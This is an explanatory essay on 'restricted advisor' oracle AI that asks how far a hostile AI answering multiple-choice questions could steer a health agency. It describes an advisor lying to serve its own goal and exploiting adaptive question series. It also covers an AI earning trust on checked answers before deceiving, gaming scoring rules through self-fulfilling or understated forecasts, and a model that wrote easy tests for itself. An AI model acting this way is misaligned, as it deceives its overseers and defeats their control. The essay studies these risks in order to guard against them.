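### The stated utility function and the AI's own goal

The utility function is part of the question, like the list of options. The AI can work out which programme would avert the most deaths without caring whether people die. It can also know the right answer and still have a reason to give a different one.

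Economists draw a similar distinction for human experts. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier gives the decision maker one utility function and the expert another, which represents the expert's own interest in the decision. A consultant who owns shares in a net manufacturer may understand that the agency wants to avert deaths, but also has a financial interest in what it decides. Training might similarly have left an AI with a goal of its own, such as pleasing its users or having its predictions come true.

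Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose studying the problem in chess. They would train some AIs to give good advice and others to give deceptively bad advice aimed at making the player lose, and the player wouldn't know which kind was advising. The player's goal of winning is exactly specified in both cases, so a perfect utility function doesn't make the advisor honest.

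The distinction also helps explain what it means for a utility function to be "fixed". In the weakest sense, the AI takes the function as given while it answers one question, and the agency can write a different function afterwards. The definition of a restricted question requires only this sense.

In a stronger sense, "fixed" means that the agency keeps the same function for a whole series of questions, which it must do for the incumbent to be a meaningful benchmark. Suppose the medicine prevents more deaths than nets do, but nets prevent more illness. If the agency alternated between counting deaths and counting illnesses, the two programmes would keep replacing each other as the incumbent. With the same function, and as long as the AI's forecasts don't change, each truthful answer gives an incumbent that scores at least as high as the last. The series therefore makes steady progress towards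 whatever the function rewards, including anything the agency put there by mistake.

Developers could also build the function into training, so that averting deaths becomes the AI's own goal. The agency couldn't then replace the goal by rewriting the question. The AI might also have a reason to lie, since a false answer that persuaded the agency to spend more on malaria next year could avert more deaths than the truth. A restricted advisor should be able to calculate with the utility function without having it as a goal.

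### Longer answers

An asker could reasonably want a ranking of the options instead of only the name of one. With a ranking, the agency would know what to fund if the supplier of the medicine went bankrupt. A ranking gives the AI only a little more room for influence, since three programmes can be ranked in six ways, compared with three possible winners.

Expected utilities would show how much the choice matters. If the medicine would avert 3,000 deaths and nets 2,500, the agency should probably choose the medicine even if it is harder to deliver. If the figures were 3,000 and 2,990, it could choose whichever was easier to run. But an AI with a reason to favour the medicine could exaggerate the gap, and the digits could carry a hidden message. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme which rewards good recommendations can also strictly reward honesty about the recommended option's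 expected utility, but not about any other part of the forecast of its results. So the agency couldn't use such a scheme to reward an honest estimate of how many children would react badly to the medicine.

The AI could also make its recommendation depend on what the agency learns before acting. It might recommend spraying if a survey finds that the insecticide works locally, and the medicine if it doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for answers like this. With three programmes and two possible survey results, there are nine possible answers.

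Reasons in prose would add the most information. They might show that the AI had misread the question or overlooked a shortage of nurses. But they would also give the AI the most room to influence people, and even true statements can do harm if the AI chooses them for their effect. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* repeats a reader's example of someone who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI predicts that the patient will soon die, the patient commits suicide in response, and the disease is gone at no cost. An AI that can only say "nets", "spraying" or "medicine" cannot make such a prediction.

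### Forecasters, planners and task-directed AIs

A restricted advisor is easy to mistake for several other systems that people have proposed:

| System | Who writes the options | Who supplies the goal | What the AI produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted advisor | The asker | The asker | The name of one option |
| Forecaster | The asker | Nobody has to state one | The likely results of each option |
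| Planner | The AI | The user, as the AI interprets the request | A plan |
| Task-directed AI | The AI | The user, in an order | A completed task |

The restricted advisor most closely resembles a forecaster. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. An expert could forecast that solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance, and leave the company to decide, or could just recommend solar.

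A forecast has an important advantage if the asker has left something out of the utility function. Suppose the AI predicts deaths, side effects and costs for all three malaria programmes. The agency might notice that the medicine would make many children ill and choose nets, even though it had never thought to include side effects in a utility function. A restricted advisor would only have said "medicine". But the forecast also gives the AI many more numbers to distort, and leaves the agency to combine them.

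A planner would design the malaria programme, and a task-directed AI, or genie, would also run it. Arbital classifies a restricted advisor as a genie with one very small kind of task. Other genies can potentially check with their user when an order is ambiguous, but a restricted advisor cannot. If the agency forgets to say whether a child who dies of pneumonia after a bout of malaria counts as a malaria death, an AI that can only name a programme has to guess.

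### Questions that only look restricted

"Which option is safest?" offers a short list of options and has a short answer, but it doesn't specify a utility function. LessWrong's *Value-laden* points out that if an AI has to cure cancer without important side effects, which side effects are important depends on what people care about. Spraying exposes families to insecticide, the medicine may encourage drug-resistant malaria, and some families may use their nets for fishing and deplete local fish stocks. To say which programme is safest, the AI would have to decide how to weigh these harms against each other. The agency could instead ask which programme would cause the fewest hospital admissions over five years, which is a restricted question but much narrower than the one it probably had in mind.

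If an AI drafts the options, the question keeps its form but loses much of its protection, because an AI that writes all three plans has already made most of the decision before anyone asks which is best. But a plan to deliver nets through schools is no more dangerous coming from an AI than from a person if the staff can follow each step and would have been willing to write it themselves. An option such as "follow the delivery schedule that the AI produces later" is worse even if a person wrote it, because choosing it gives the AI an open-ended question to answer.

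The utility function might also refer to the asker's approval, for example by scoring each programme on how pleased the agency's directors will be in five years. The AI would then favour programmes that look good, and might rank visible teams of sprayers above a medicine whose benefits only show up in surveys. Yudkowsky worried in the Arbital discussion that an AI seeking approval would find a proposal that people would mistakenly accept and that would kill them. An AI choosing from three ordinary programmes has much less opportunity to find such a proposal.

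Even with a short list, the directors might trust the AI so much that they would be most pleased with whatever it recommended. Each of the three answers could then be correct if the AI gave it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same problem in the stock market, where a prediction that prices will fall can come true by making people sell. If several predictions would come true once made, somebody has to decide which is better for people, and the AI needs human values again. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a useful test. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether the oracle speaks or stays silent. A question about the directors' approval could easily fail this test, while one about malaria deaths will usually pass, unless the AI is so famous that donors rush to support whatever it names.

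The agency may also leave out "none of these". Under the definition, the AI must always choose a programme, so if all three would do harm, it has to name the least harmful. The agency could add "fund nothing" as a fourth option, which scores zero deaths averted. That option would still lose to any programme expected to save even one life, however expensive, because the utility function doesn't count the money left over. For "fund nothing" to compete with such programmes, the agency would have to count the good it could do with that money elsewhere.

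Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition allows a blank answer, where the oracle produces no output. This is different from recommending that the agency fund nothing. A blank could be useful when the programmes are nearly equal, but the agency should specify how small the difference must be, perhaps fewer than 100 expected deaths. Otherwise the AI decides when to withhold an answer. In a series of questions there is less need for a blank, because the AI can name the incumbent again when none of the new options is better.

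## How far bounded answers can steer events

An AI that names one of three options gives the asker at most 1.58 bits of information. In general, a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two options and two bits for four.

A few bits can still have large effects. If one of the malaria programmes on the agency's list would start an epidemic, the AI needs only 1.58 bits to pick it. The limit matters because it confines the AI to plans on the list. The danger depends on how many plans the AI can choose among and how many of those are disastrous.

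### One question

Suppose each option has a probability p of being disastrous in some way that the asker has missed. In the worst case, the AI aims to cause a disaster and recognises every disastrous option, so it will succeed if the list contains one. If the n options are independent, they are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. With three options and a p of one in a million, the risk is about three in a million.

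If the agency picked from the same list by rolling a die, it would face a one-in-a-million risk. So even the most hostile AI can at most triple the risk the agency took on when it wrote the options.

The limit of np holds even if the options aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If all three programmes relied on the same untested insecticide, they would probably be disastrous together or not at all, and the risk would be closer to p than to 3p.

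The figure of one in a million is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p, and it is presumably much lower for bed nets, which people have used for decades, than for releasing genetically engineered mosquitoes. If every option is acceptable, p is zero, and the worst the AI can do is make the agency fund the least useful of the three programmes.

Paul Christiano made a similar case for very short answers in a 2010 post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He imagined getting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, from an untrusted AI. A valid proof could still contain a threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. If a filter reports only whether the AI succeeded, the AI can send just one bit, and people can think through both possible messages beforehand. The agency can do the same with three programmes, and could spend a month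 investigating each before it asks anything.

This reasoning assumes that the reply conveys only the name of an option. If the agency also notices the minute of the hour when the answer arrives, it can receive 180 different replies, or about 7.5 bits. The agency can remove the extra information by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### Picking at random from the best few

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proved a similar limit in 2015 for what Taylor called a quantilizer, an AI that doesn't maximise its utility function. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer, which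 picks from the top 10%, is at most 10 times the cost of relying on the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, it is at most 100 times.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer keeping the top tenth of actions can make each of them at most ten times as likely as before. If a person would do something terrible once in a million times, the quantilizer will do it at most ten times in a million.

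The same arithmetic applies to a list of three options. If the agency's staff would draft a plan once in a million attempts, it has at most a three-in-a-million chance of being on the list, so the AI can't choose it more often than that. Three options therefore give the same guarantee as a quantilizer that picks from the top third, and 201 options the same guarantee as one that picks from roughly the top 0.5%.

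With a restricted question, people write the drafts themselves, so the guarantee holds even if the AI is hostile, as long as the AI has no influence over what they write. A quantilizer, by contrast, has to pick at random as its designers intended, and it needs an accurate model of what people would do.

Both guarantees cover hidden harms but not lost benefits. Suppose the nurses who deliver the seasonal medicine also spot measles cases, and the agency's utility function doesn't count measles. An AI choosing by that function might drop the medicine and lose the measles detection that the staff would often have achieved by accident. Carey proves that if unstated benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the human distribution exactly gives any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either pure copying or pure maximising has a better guarantee than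 a quantilizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using records of people playing. Each gave the AI a flawed measure of success. In a pinball game, the measure was the score, which a maximising AI can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table indefinitely. In another task, the measure rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the maximising AI made it lean until it fell over.

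The quantilizers did better than the maximisers by the true measure in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation with the one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in driving a car up a hill. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. These small experiments suggest that choosing among things people would do anyway avoids some severe failures, but doesn't reliably improve on copying people.

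### A list written in advance

One choice among three programmes won't help the agency much, so it will want to ask again. Suppose it writes all the programmes before the first question, starts with one as the incumbent, adds two more in each round, and acts only on the final winner.

After T rounds the AI has seen 1 + 2T programmes. It can make any of them the final winner by choosing it when it appears and keeping it from then on. After 100 rounds it can therefore pick from 201 programmes. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the risk of a disastrous winner is at most about 0.02%. If that chance is one in a thousand, the limit rises to about 20%, so a long series needs much more careful drafting than a single question.

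The AI sends about 158 bits in those hundred answers, but most of the bits don't affect the outcome, because picking one final winner out of 201 takes fewer than eight.

Usefulness also grows with the number of plans the AI can compare. If the quality of the agency's drafts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of three drafts will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 201 will be about 2.75 above it. If the average programme averts 2,000 deaths and the standard deviation is 500, a truthful and accurate AI would find a programme that averts about 2,420 deaths with one question, and about 3,370 with a hundred.

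The benefit rises much more slowly than the limit on the risk. Going from 3 programmes to 201 multiplies the limit by 67, while the improvement over an average draft a little more than triples. Another hundred rounds would double the limit and add only about 0.2 standard deviations to the improvement, or roughly 110 deaths averted. The agency might still think that worthwhile, since the risk would be at most 0.04%, but at some point the time its staff spend drafting will be worth more than the added improvement.

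These limits apply to a hostile AI. If an AI makes honest mistakes that are unrelated to which programmes are disastrous, the final winner will be disastrous with probability of about p, however long the series is.

### Options that depend on earlier answers

Few people would write 201 programmes before asking their first question. They would more naturally look at each winner and write the next two options to try to improve on it. This makes the series adaptive, so the answers can lead to far more plans.

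In the first round the AI can choose among three programmes. Each possible answer leads the agency to write two new ones, and they may be different for each answer, so the second round brings in up to six more and the total is nine. By the third round there are nine possible histories of answers, each with its own two new options, which adds 18 and makes 27. After T rounds the total is

1 + 2 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(T−1)) = 3^T

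The agency sees only 1 + 2T of these, because it writes only the lists that the actual answers lead to. The others are programmes it would have written if the AI had answered differently.

After 12 rounds, the answers could lead to any of up to 531,441 programmes. With p at one in a million, the limit on the risk is 53%. After 13 rounds there are up to 1,594,323 programmes and the limit is above 100%, so it gives no information about the risk. If the programmes were independent, an AI that could foresee all of them would have about an 80% chance of finding a disastrous one. In practice they would not be, since later drafts are mostly variations on earlier ones, and there may be disastrous programmes that no sequence of answers would lead the agency to write.

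The AI can exploit all this only if it knows what the agency would write after every possible sequence of answers. An AI that can't predict the agency at all can only recognise a disastrous programme when it appears on the list. Over 13 rounds it sees 27 programmes, and the risk is at most 0.0027%, the same as if the agency had written them in advance.

Most AIs would fall in between. The table assumes a hundred rounds, a p of one in a million, and an AI that can predict the agency's drafts perfectly for some number of rounds ahead but not at all beyond that.

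| Rounds ahead the AI can predict | Programmes it can consider | Risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 597 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 5,265 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 46,413 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 10,687,869 | no useful limit |

If the AI can look k rounds ahead, each new round lets it foresee a further 2 × 3^k programmes, so a little more foresight makes a large difference. A committee that argues over its drafts is probably hard to predict five rounds ahead, but a computer program that generates options by a fixed rule may be very easy to predict, especially if the AI has seen its code. The agency can make itself less predictable by drafting more options than it needs and choosing two at random.

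An AI may be able to push outcomes in one direction without predicting exact drafts. Suppose the agency offers two doses of a medicine in every round, one 5% higher than the current dose and one 5% lower. An AI that always picks the higher dose will raise it about 131-fold in a hundred rounds, though no single step will look alarming. To prevent this, the agency should set a maximum dose before the series starts and check each option against that maximum as well as against the current dose.

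Quantilizers have the same weakness. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent acts many times. A quantilizer that picks from the top third can make any action up to three times as likely, so it can make a sequence of T actions up to 3^T times as likely. A sequence that a person would almost never follow can become quite probable, even though every action in it is fairly ordinary.

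### Searching by comparison

Adaptive series are tempting because they are efficient. Suppose the town council has decided to build a flood wall and wants the best height between 0 and 8 metres. The council's utility rises steadily up to that height and falls steadily after it.

The council starts with 4 metres as the incumbent and asks the AI to compare it with 2 and 6. If 4 wins, the best height is between 2 and 6 metres. If 2 wins, it is between 0 and 4, and if 6 wins, it is between 4 and 8. Each result halves the range and leaves the winner in the middle, so the council can repeat the procedure with the winner as the new incumbent. After ten rounds the range is less than a centimetre wide.

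If the council writes its list in advance, ten rounds cover only 21 heights and leave a range about 73 centimetres wide. Matching the adaptive series would take 2,047 heights and 1,023 questions.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* that a similar method works for problems with many adjustable features. They studied how to minimise a function when the only available information is which of two settings gives the lower value. One of their examples is an eye test, in which the optician swaps lenses and asks "better or worse?" Their method picks one feature at random, searches along it by repeatedly halving the range, and then picks another.

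The method needs a cost function shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards by at least some minimum amount. For a utility function this means a single rounded hill. The results depend on how reliable the comparisons are:

- If each comparison is right with a fixed probability above one half, the remaining error shrinks exponentially. The exponent grows with at least the square root of the number of questions.
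- If comparisons become less reliable as the settings get closer, progress is slower. With ordinary bell-curve noise, it takes about four times as many questions to halve the error.

The slower rate matches the best achievable with noisy numerical scores, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features. Jamieson and colleagues found this surprising, since a comparison seems to contain much less information than a score. The result means that a restricted advisor loses little by giving only names. It also means that short answers alone do little to contain an AI, because people can use a series of them to locate almost any plan within a large range.

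An advisor that could also say which way to change each feature might be faster still. With noisy measurements of slope, doubling the number of questions halves the error.

The method deals with mistakes by repeating a question until the answer is clear. This works for an optician's patient, who may choose differently the next time they compare two similar lenses. It doesn't help if an AI gives the same wrong answer every time, whether on purpose or because its forecasts are flawed.

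Most real plans are also harder to optimise than the height of a wall. The best malaria programme might combine nets in one district with medicine in another, but the agency might never try that combination if every small change to its current plan makes things worse. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (2025) covers functions with several peaks. Its methods reuse earlier results to decide where to look next, as an adaptive asker does. But the paper measures how long they take to find a point where the function is nearly flat, which may be only one of the lower peaks.

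More features can also require more queries. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a lower limit on the number of queries needed in the worst case for functions with a simple bowl-like shape ("oracle" here means any source of answers, not an AI). The limit grows nearly as the square of the number of features, so ten times as many features can require nearly a hundred times as many queries. It applies even if every answer is an exact score and the asker has unlimited time and memory. An asker who receives only names can't do better, since anyone with the exact scores could work out the names.

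An adaptive series of questions is therefore extremely efficient for adjusting a few features of a plan that is already roughly right, but much less efficient for designing a complicated plan from scratch. A hostile AI has less trouble with complicated plans because it doesn't have to find the best one, only a bad one that the asker can be led to write.

### Safe answers that combine badly

So far the agency has acted only on the final winner. If it carries out each winner as it goes, the answers can also interact. Spraying houses with an insecticide and handing out nets treated with the same chemical may each be a good idea, but doing both across a whole region could favour mosquitoes that resist the chemical, until neither measure works.

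Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more abstract example. Suppose people are confident that no message of up to 5 bits is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is one of 32 messages that people consider safe, but together they form one of 1,024 messages, and nobody has established that all of those are safe. The two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over two questions, unless its objective covers only the question it is currently answering.

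They suggest verifying the first half before asking for the second, which is possible only if the first half can be tested alone. For example, a lock might have two dials, each with 32 positions. If the first dial clicks at the right position, the owner can test the oracle's first answer immediately and detect a wrong number. If the lock opens only when both dials are right, the owner can't test either answer alone.

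A dangerous 10-bit message is hard to imagine, since most sentences are longer than that. A series of restricted questions is a more realistic danger, because each answer leads to an action. In the series of a hundred rounds with 201 programmes written in advance, a hostile AI can get the agency to carry out any of about 20,000 pairs of programmes. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous in combination, this adds at most 2% to the risk. But there are also about 1.3 million possible sets of three, and if each is as risky as a pair, the calculation no longer gives a useful limit on the risk.

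Writing the options in advance is therefore not enough if the agency acts after every answer. It also has to consider each new programme together with everything it is already doing. Some combinations are easy to rule out. For example, the agency could decide at the start never to use the same insecticide on nets and walls, and remove any option that would break that rule.

Verification is harder for malaria programmes than for locks. If the agency funds the medicine and deaths fall, it still doesn't know whether nets would have done better. But before it asks the next question, it can at least check whether the medicine had the expected effect and whether anything went badly wrong. These checks would catch many disasters that build up gradually, but not one that happens all at once or takes ten years to appear.

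### What a smart ordering can achieve

The 2012 commenter hoped that a smart ordering of questions would let people get a lot done "quite safely". In the most efficient orderings, each question depends on earlier answers, and this dependence also lets a hostile AI reach plans that the asker never looked at. This doesn't mean that every efficient ordering is dangerous.

The flood wall is a good example of a safe case. Ten adaptive rounds can reach 2,047 heights, the same ones the council would have had to list in advance. A hostile AI could pick the lowest option every time and leave the town with a wall four millimetres high, but it could only produce a wall between 0 and 8 metres. If the council can accept every height in that range, no sequence of answers can do worse than waste money or leave the town about as exposed as it was before.

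An adaptive series of questions can be safe if the asker decides in advance which family of plans to search and checks that the whole family is acceptable. The asker can do this for the height of a wall, the number of nets per household or the timing of a vaccination campaign, but not if they keep inventing new kinds of plan. After 13 rounds, they would have to identify all 1.6 million programmes within reach, and checking those at one a minute without a break would take three years.

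A final inspection helps less when the series of questions is fully adaptive. Suppose an independent reviewer examines the winner and catches 99% of disastrous programmes. With a list written in advance, this cuts the risk by a factor of 100. In a fully adaptive series, each extra round triples the number of programmes within reach, so the limit still becomes useless after 17 rounds instead of 13.

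Checking individual answers limits the AI much more. If the agency can establish for certain which answer is right in a round, the AI has no freedom in that round, so only the unchecked rounds multiply the number of programmes it can reach. In a hundred adaptive rounds with 95 checked answers, the AI can reach at most 243 programmes, not many more than it could in a hundred rounds with a fixed list.

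This gives some support to starting with questions whose answers people can check, but only if they keep checking. A hostile AI could answer those questions correctly to earn trust, then choose answers that serve its own goals once people stopped checking. A good record on past questions is useful evidence of an AI's forecasting ability, but much weaker evidence of how it will answer when nobody can tell whether it is lying.

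The other ordering, suggested by Bostrom's remark about wise askers, starts with questions whose answers make later steps safer. But early answers have the most influence. If the agency began by asking which of three methods it should use to draft its later lists of options, the answer would affect all of those lists. Asking such a question early would make sense only if the agency could check the answer or would be content with any of the three methods.

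An asker who can't check the answers can still limit how often those answers affect the options. The agency could write a hundred new programmes, run 50 rounds, and then write a hundred more in response to the winner. If the people who write the second list see only the winner and not the earlier answers, the process could lead to any of 101 × 101 = 10,201 programmes. With p at one in a million, the risk is at most about 1%. That is 50 times the limit for a single fixed list, but the agency gets one chance to learn from what the AI has told it.

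## Rewarding the advisor for a true answer

Limiting the options and the number of questions reduces the harm that a false answer can do, but it gives the advisor no reason to answer truthfully. Developers can try to supply a reason in training by giving the advisor a numerical reward for each answer. Training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more common, so the health agency needs a reward that is highest, on average, when the advisor names the programme that really is best.

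Suppose training works perfectly, so the AI always gives the answer it expects to receive the highest reward. Real training can leave an AI with other goals, but a reward that is higher for lying than for telling the truth would be a problem even without those goals.

The agency can't simply reward correct answers, because it sees only the results of the programme it funds. It has to reward either accurate forecasts of those results or the results themselves.

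### Paying for accurate forecasts

Statisticians have long known how to reward a forecaster for honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster's expected reward is highest when the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. The best-known example deducts the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where a programme's success counts as 1 and its failure as 0.

If the AI believes that programme A has a 60% chance of success and says so, it loses 0.4² = 0.16 when A succeeds and 0.6² = 0.36 when A fails, for an average loss of 0.24. If it exaggerates and says 80%, the average loss rises to 0.28. For a true belief p and a stated forecast r, the average loss is

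(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the forecast is honest, and the second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so only an honest forecast is optimal.

Many payments that look reasonable don't have this property. If the agency deducted the gap itself instead of its square, the AI would lose 0.48 on average by honestly forecasting a 60% chance that A would succeed, but only 0.40 by claiming that success was certain, so it would learn to sound certain about everything.

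Chen and colleagues use a version of the squared rule that works for any number of outcomes. The reward is twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. With two outcomes, this equals 1 minus twice the loss above, so it rewards the same behaviour.

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero when the result is certain. A weather forecaster can't change this term, but an AI whose forecasts influence events can reduce its loss by making the world more predictable. Most of the difficulties with rewarding accuracy come from this.

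### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 2012, Muehlhauser discussed a kind of oracle called a "Predictor", which takes in data and gives probabilities for future data. If it is powerful enough, its model of the world will include people asking it questions and reacting to its answers. The right probability then depends on the answer it gives. Muehlhauser concluded that such a system would in effect select self-fulfilling predictions, which amounts to having a goal that nobody gave it.

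A reader of his entry described two extreme cases. In one, the chance of an event always equals the forecast. For example, savers might react to forecasts of a bank's collapse by withdrawing just enough money that a 30% forecast produces a 30% chance of collapse, and likewise for every other number. Every forecast is then correct, but some score better than others. A forecast of 50% has an average loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have no loss. The scoring rule gives the AI a reason to make the bank either certain to survive or certain to collapse, and no reason to prefer survival.

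In the other case, an event happens only if the forecast is below 50%. Suppose the health agency sprays whenever the AI puts the chance of an outbreak at 50% or more, spraying always works, and there is always an outbreak without it. No forecast can be correct, because a low one leads to an outbreak and a high one prevents it. The AI gets its best score by saying exactly 50%, after which the agency sprays and nobody falls ill. But the AI can be certain that this forecast will prevent an outbreak, so even its best-scoring forecast isn't what it believes.

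Other readers doubted that a predictor would behave like this. A program that only updates probabilities doesn't search its possible outputs for the one that will score best, and one reader saw no reason it should "want" to be right any more than wrong. Another suggested having the system answer "LOOPY" when its forecast would depend too much on which answer it gave.

These objections weaken the claim that every powerful predictor will have such a goal, but some might acquire one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests that an AI could learn to search for high-scoring predictions, or that competition could favour systems that happen to score well. An AI trained only on past events could also start to exploit its influence once people act on its forecasts. Hudson adds that the results could be harmful, since dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

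Restricted questions remove part of the problem, because the AI has to work out what would happen if the agency funded the medicine, not guess how the agency will react to its answer. But its answer still determines which programme the agency funds.

### An oracle that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer

Somebody in the 2012 discussion proposed attaching a random device to the predictor, so that it would occasionally give no prediction, and asking what would happen in that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke developed a similar idea into what they call a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

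1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random device occasionally triggers an "erasure". Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it until F is known and then scores it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

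The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The oracle earns the most by giving the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating its readers can't help, because whenever it has readers its reward is already fixed at zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this scheme for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would do anything to escape. It depends on an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with. It also depends on people not asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then have to forecast a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

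In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. Published predictions influenced investors and customers, so a company whose prediction was published made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6.

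The network learned only when its predictions were erased. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on published ones. Once it had learned to predict perfectly the profits companies make when no forecast is published, every published forecast would be too low by 30% of its value, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

That error results from removing the incentive to manipulate. If the network had been rewarded for accurate published forecasts, it could have predicted a profit of 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing that forecast would also have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

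The forecasts can also become useless if people rely on them too much. In 2012, a reader imagined governments and businesses depending so heavily on predictors that every forecast would be that the economy would crash without them.

The counterfactual oracle works well for questions about things that people can't influence, such as next year's rainfall. It works badly for restricted questions, because people can't follow advice that was erased before they read it. If the answer "medicine" is erased, the agency will fund whatever it would have funded anyway, perhaps nets, and there will be no data on the medicine to score the answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the similar example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment after an erasure.

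The agency could have a computer choose a programme at random after each erasure and score the oracle's forecast for that programme. But if the agency makes ten decisions a year and erases 2% of the answers, it will have a forecast to score only about once every five years, and will then have to wait another five years to count the deaths.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) constructs a counterfactual oracle differently, as part of an approach in which an AI plans using a model of a world that designers have deliberately made different from the real one. That imagined world could easily include a funded medicine programme. But nobody can count deaths in it, so the agency would still need other evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

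### Choosing from a permitted list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a list of safe answers, is closer to a restricted advisor. People always read its choice, and its reward depends on what happens next, so self-fulfilling answers are possible again. The operators should therefore ask only "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer doesn't depend on the oracle's reply. "Which programme will the agency fund?" is a particularly bad question for an advisor whose advice the agency always follows, because any answer would come true.

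If the advisor is asked which share will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest basing its reward on the final rank of the share it chooses. The best share earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between. This works for shares because anyone can look up how each one did, but the agency can't look up how the other two malaria programmes would have done.

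For such cases they propose funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle for the difference. If the agency had two similar regions, it could follow the advice in one and use one of the remaining programmes in the other. With the same figures for deaths averted as before, the expected rewards are:

| Programme the AI names | Deaths averted by it | Average for the random alternative | Expected reward |
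|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal medicine | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Bed nets | 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 |
| Indoor spraying | 1,500 | 2,750 | −1,250 |

The AI earns the most by giving the true answer, and it doesn't have to forecast anything. The comparison also removes luck that affects both regions, such as an unusually dry year. But the region with the random programme has 1,000 more deaths, on average, than if it had also received the medicine. That is a large loss for a test, although it might be much smaller for a funder that already supports many different projects.

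Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the reward be episodic, so that the oracle gains nothing from events after the current question and has no reason to coordinate its answers. This rule is hard to follow in malaria programmes. If the agency asks a new question every year but scores each answer by deaths over five years, the first answer can influence the next four questions, and the decisions based on those questions will affect the deaths that determine the first reward. The oracle would then have a reason to steer the later questions. The agency could avoid this by waiting five years between questions, or by scoring each answer on something it can measure sooner, such as infections in the first six months.

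It could also reward the answer immediately, based on how good its staff think the advice is. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method of this kind, called MONA, which rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of later results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, and it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, writing easy tests no longer increased its reward, because the overseer set the reward for the tests.

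MONA removes the incentive to set up a reward several steps in advance, which is also the purpose of episodic reward. The drawback is that the AI gets credit only for advice whose value the overseer can recognise. An advisor trained this way would learn to name the programme the agency's staff would judge best, and would have no incentive to use a better forecast of its own if the staff couldn't follow it.

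### The option that nobody tries

The agency might prefer to ask the AI for a forecast of every option, reward it only for accuracy, and make the choice itself. This gives the AI a reason to prefer predictable programmes, even though it seems safer than rewarding results because the AI gets no direct benefit from one outcome over another.

Suppose programme A has a 60% chance of success and programme B has a 10% chance. The agency funds whichever has the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the squared rule. It can't score the other forecast, because that programme never happens.

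| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Programme funded | Real chance of success | AI's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The AI gets the agency to fund B by understating A's chances. B will almost certainly fail, and the AI earns a better score because failure is easy to predict. The agency will never discover the lie, because its records will contain only an accurate forecast that B had a 10% chance of success.

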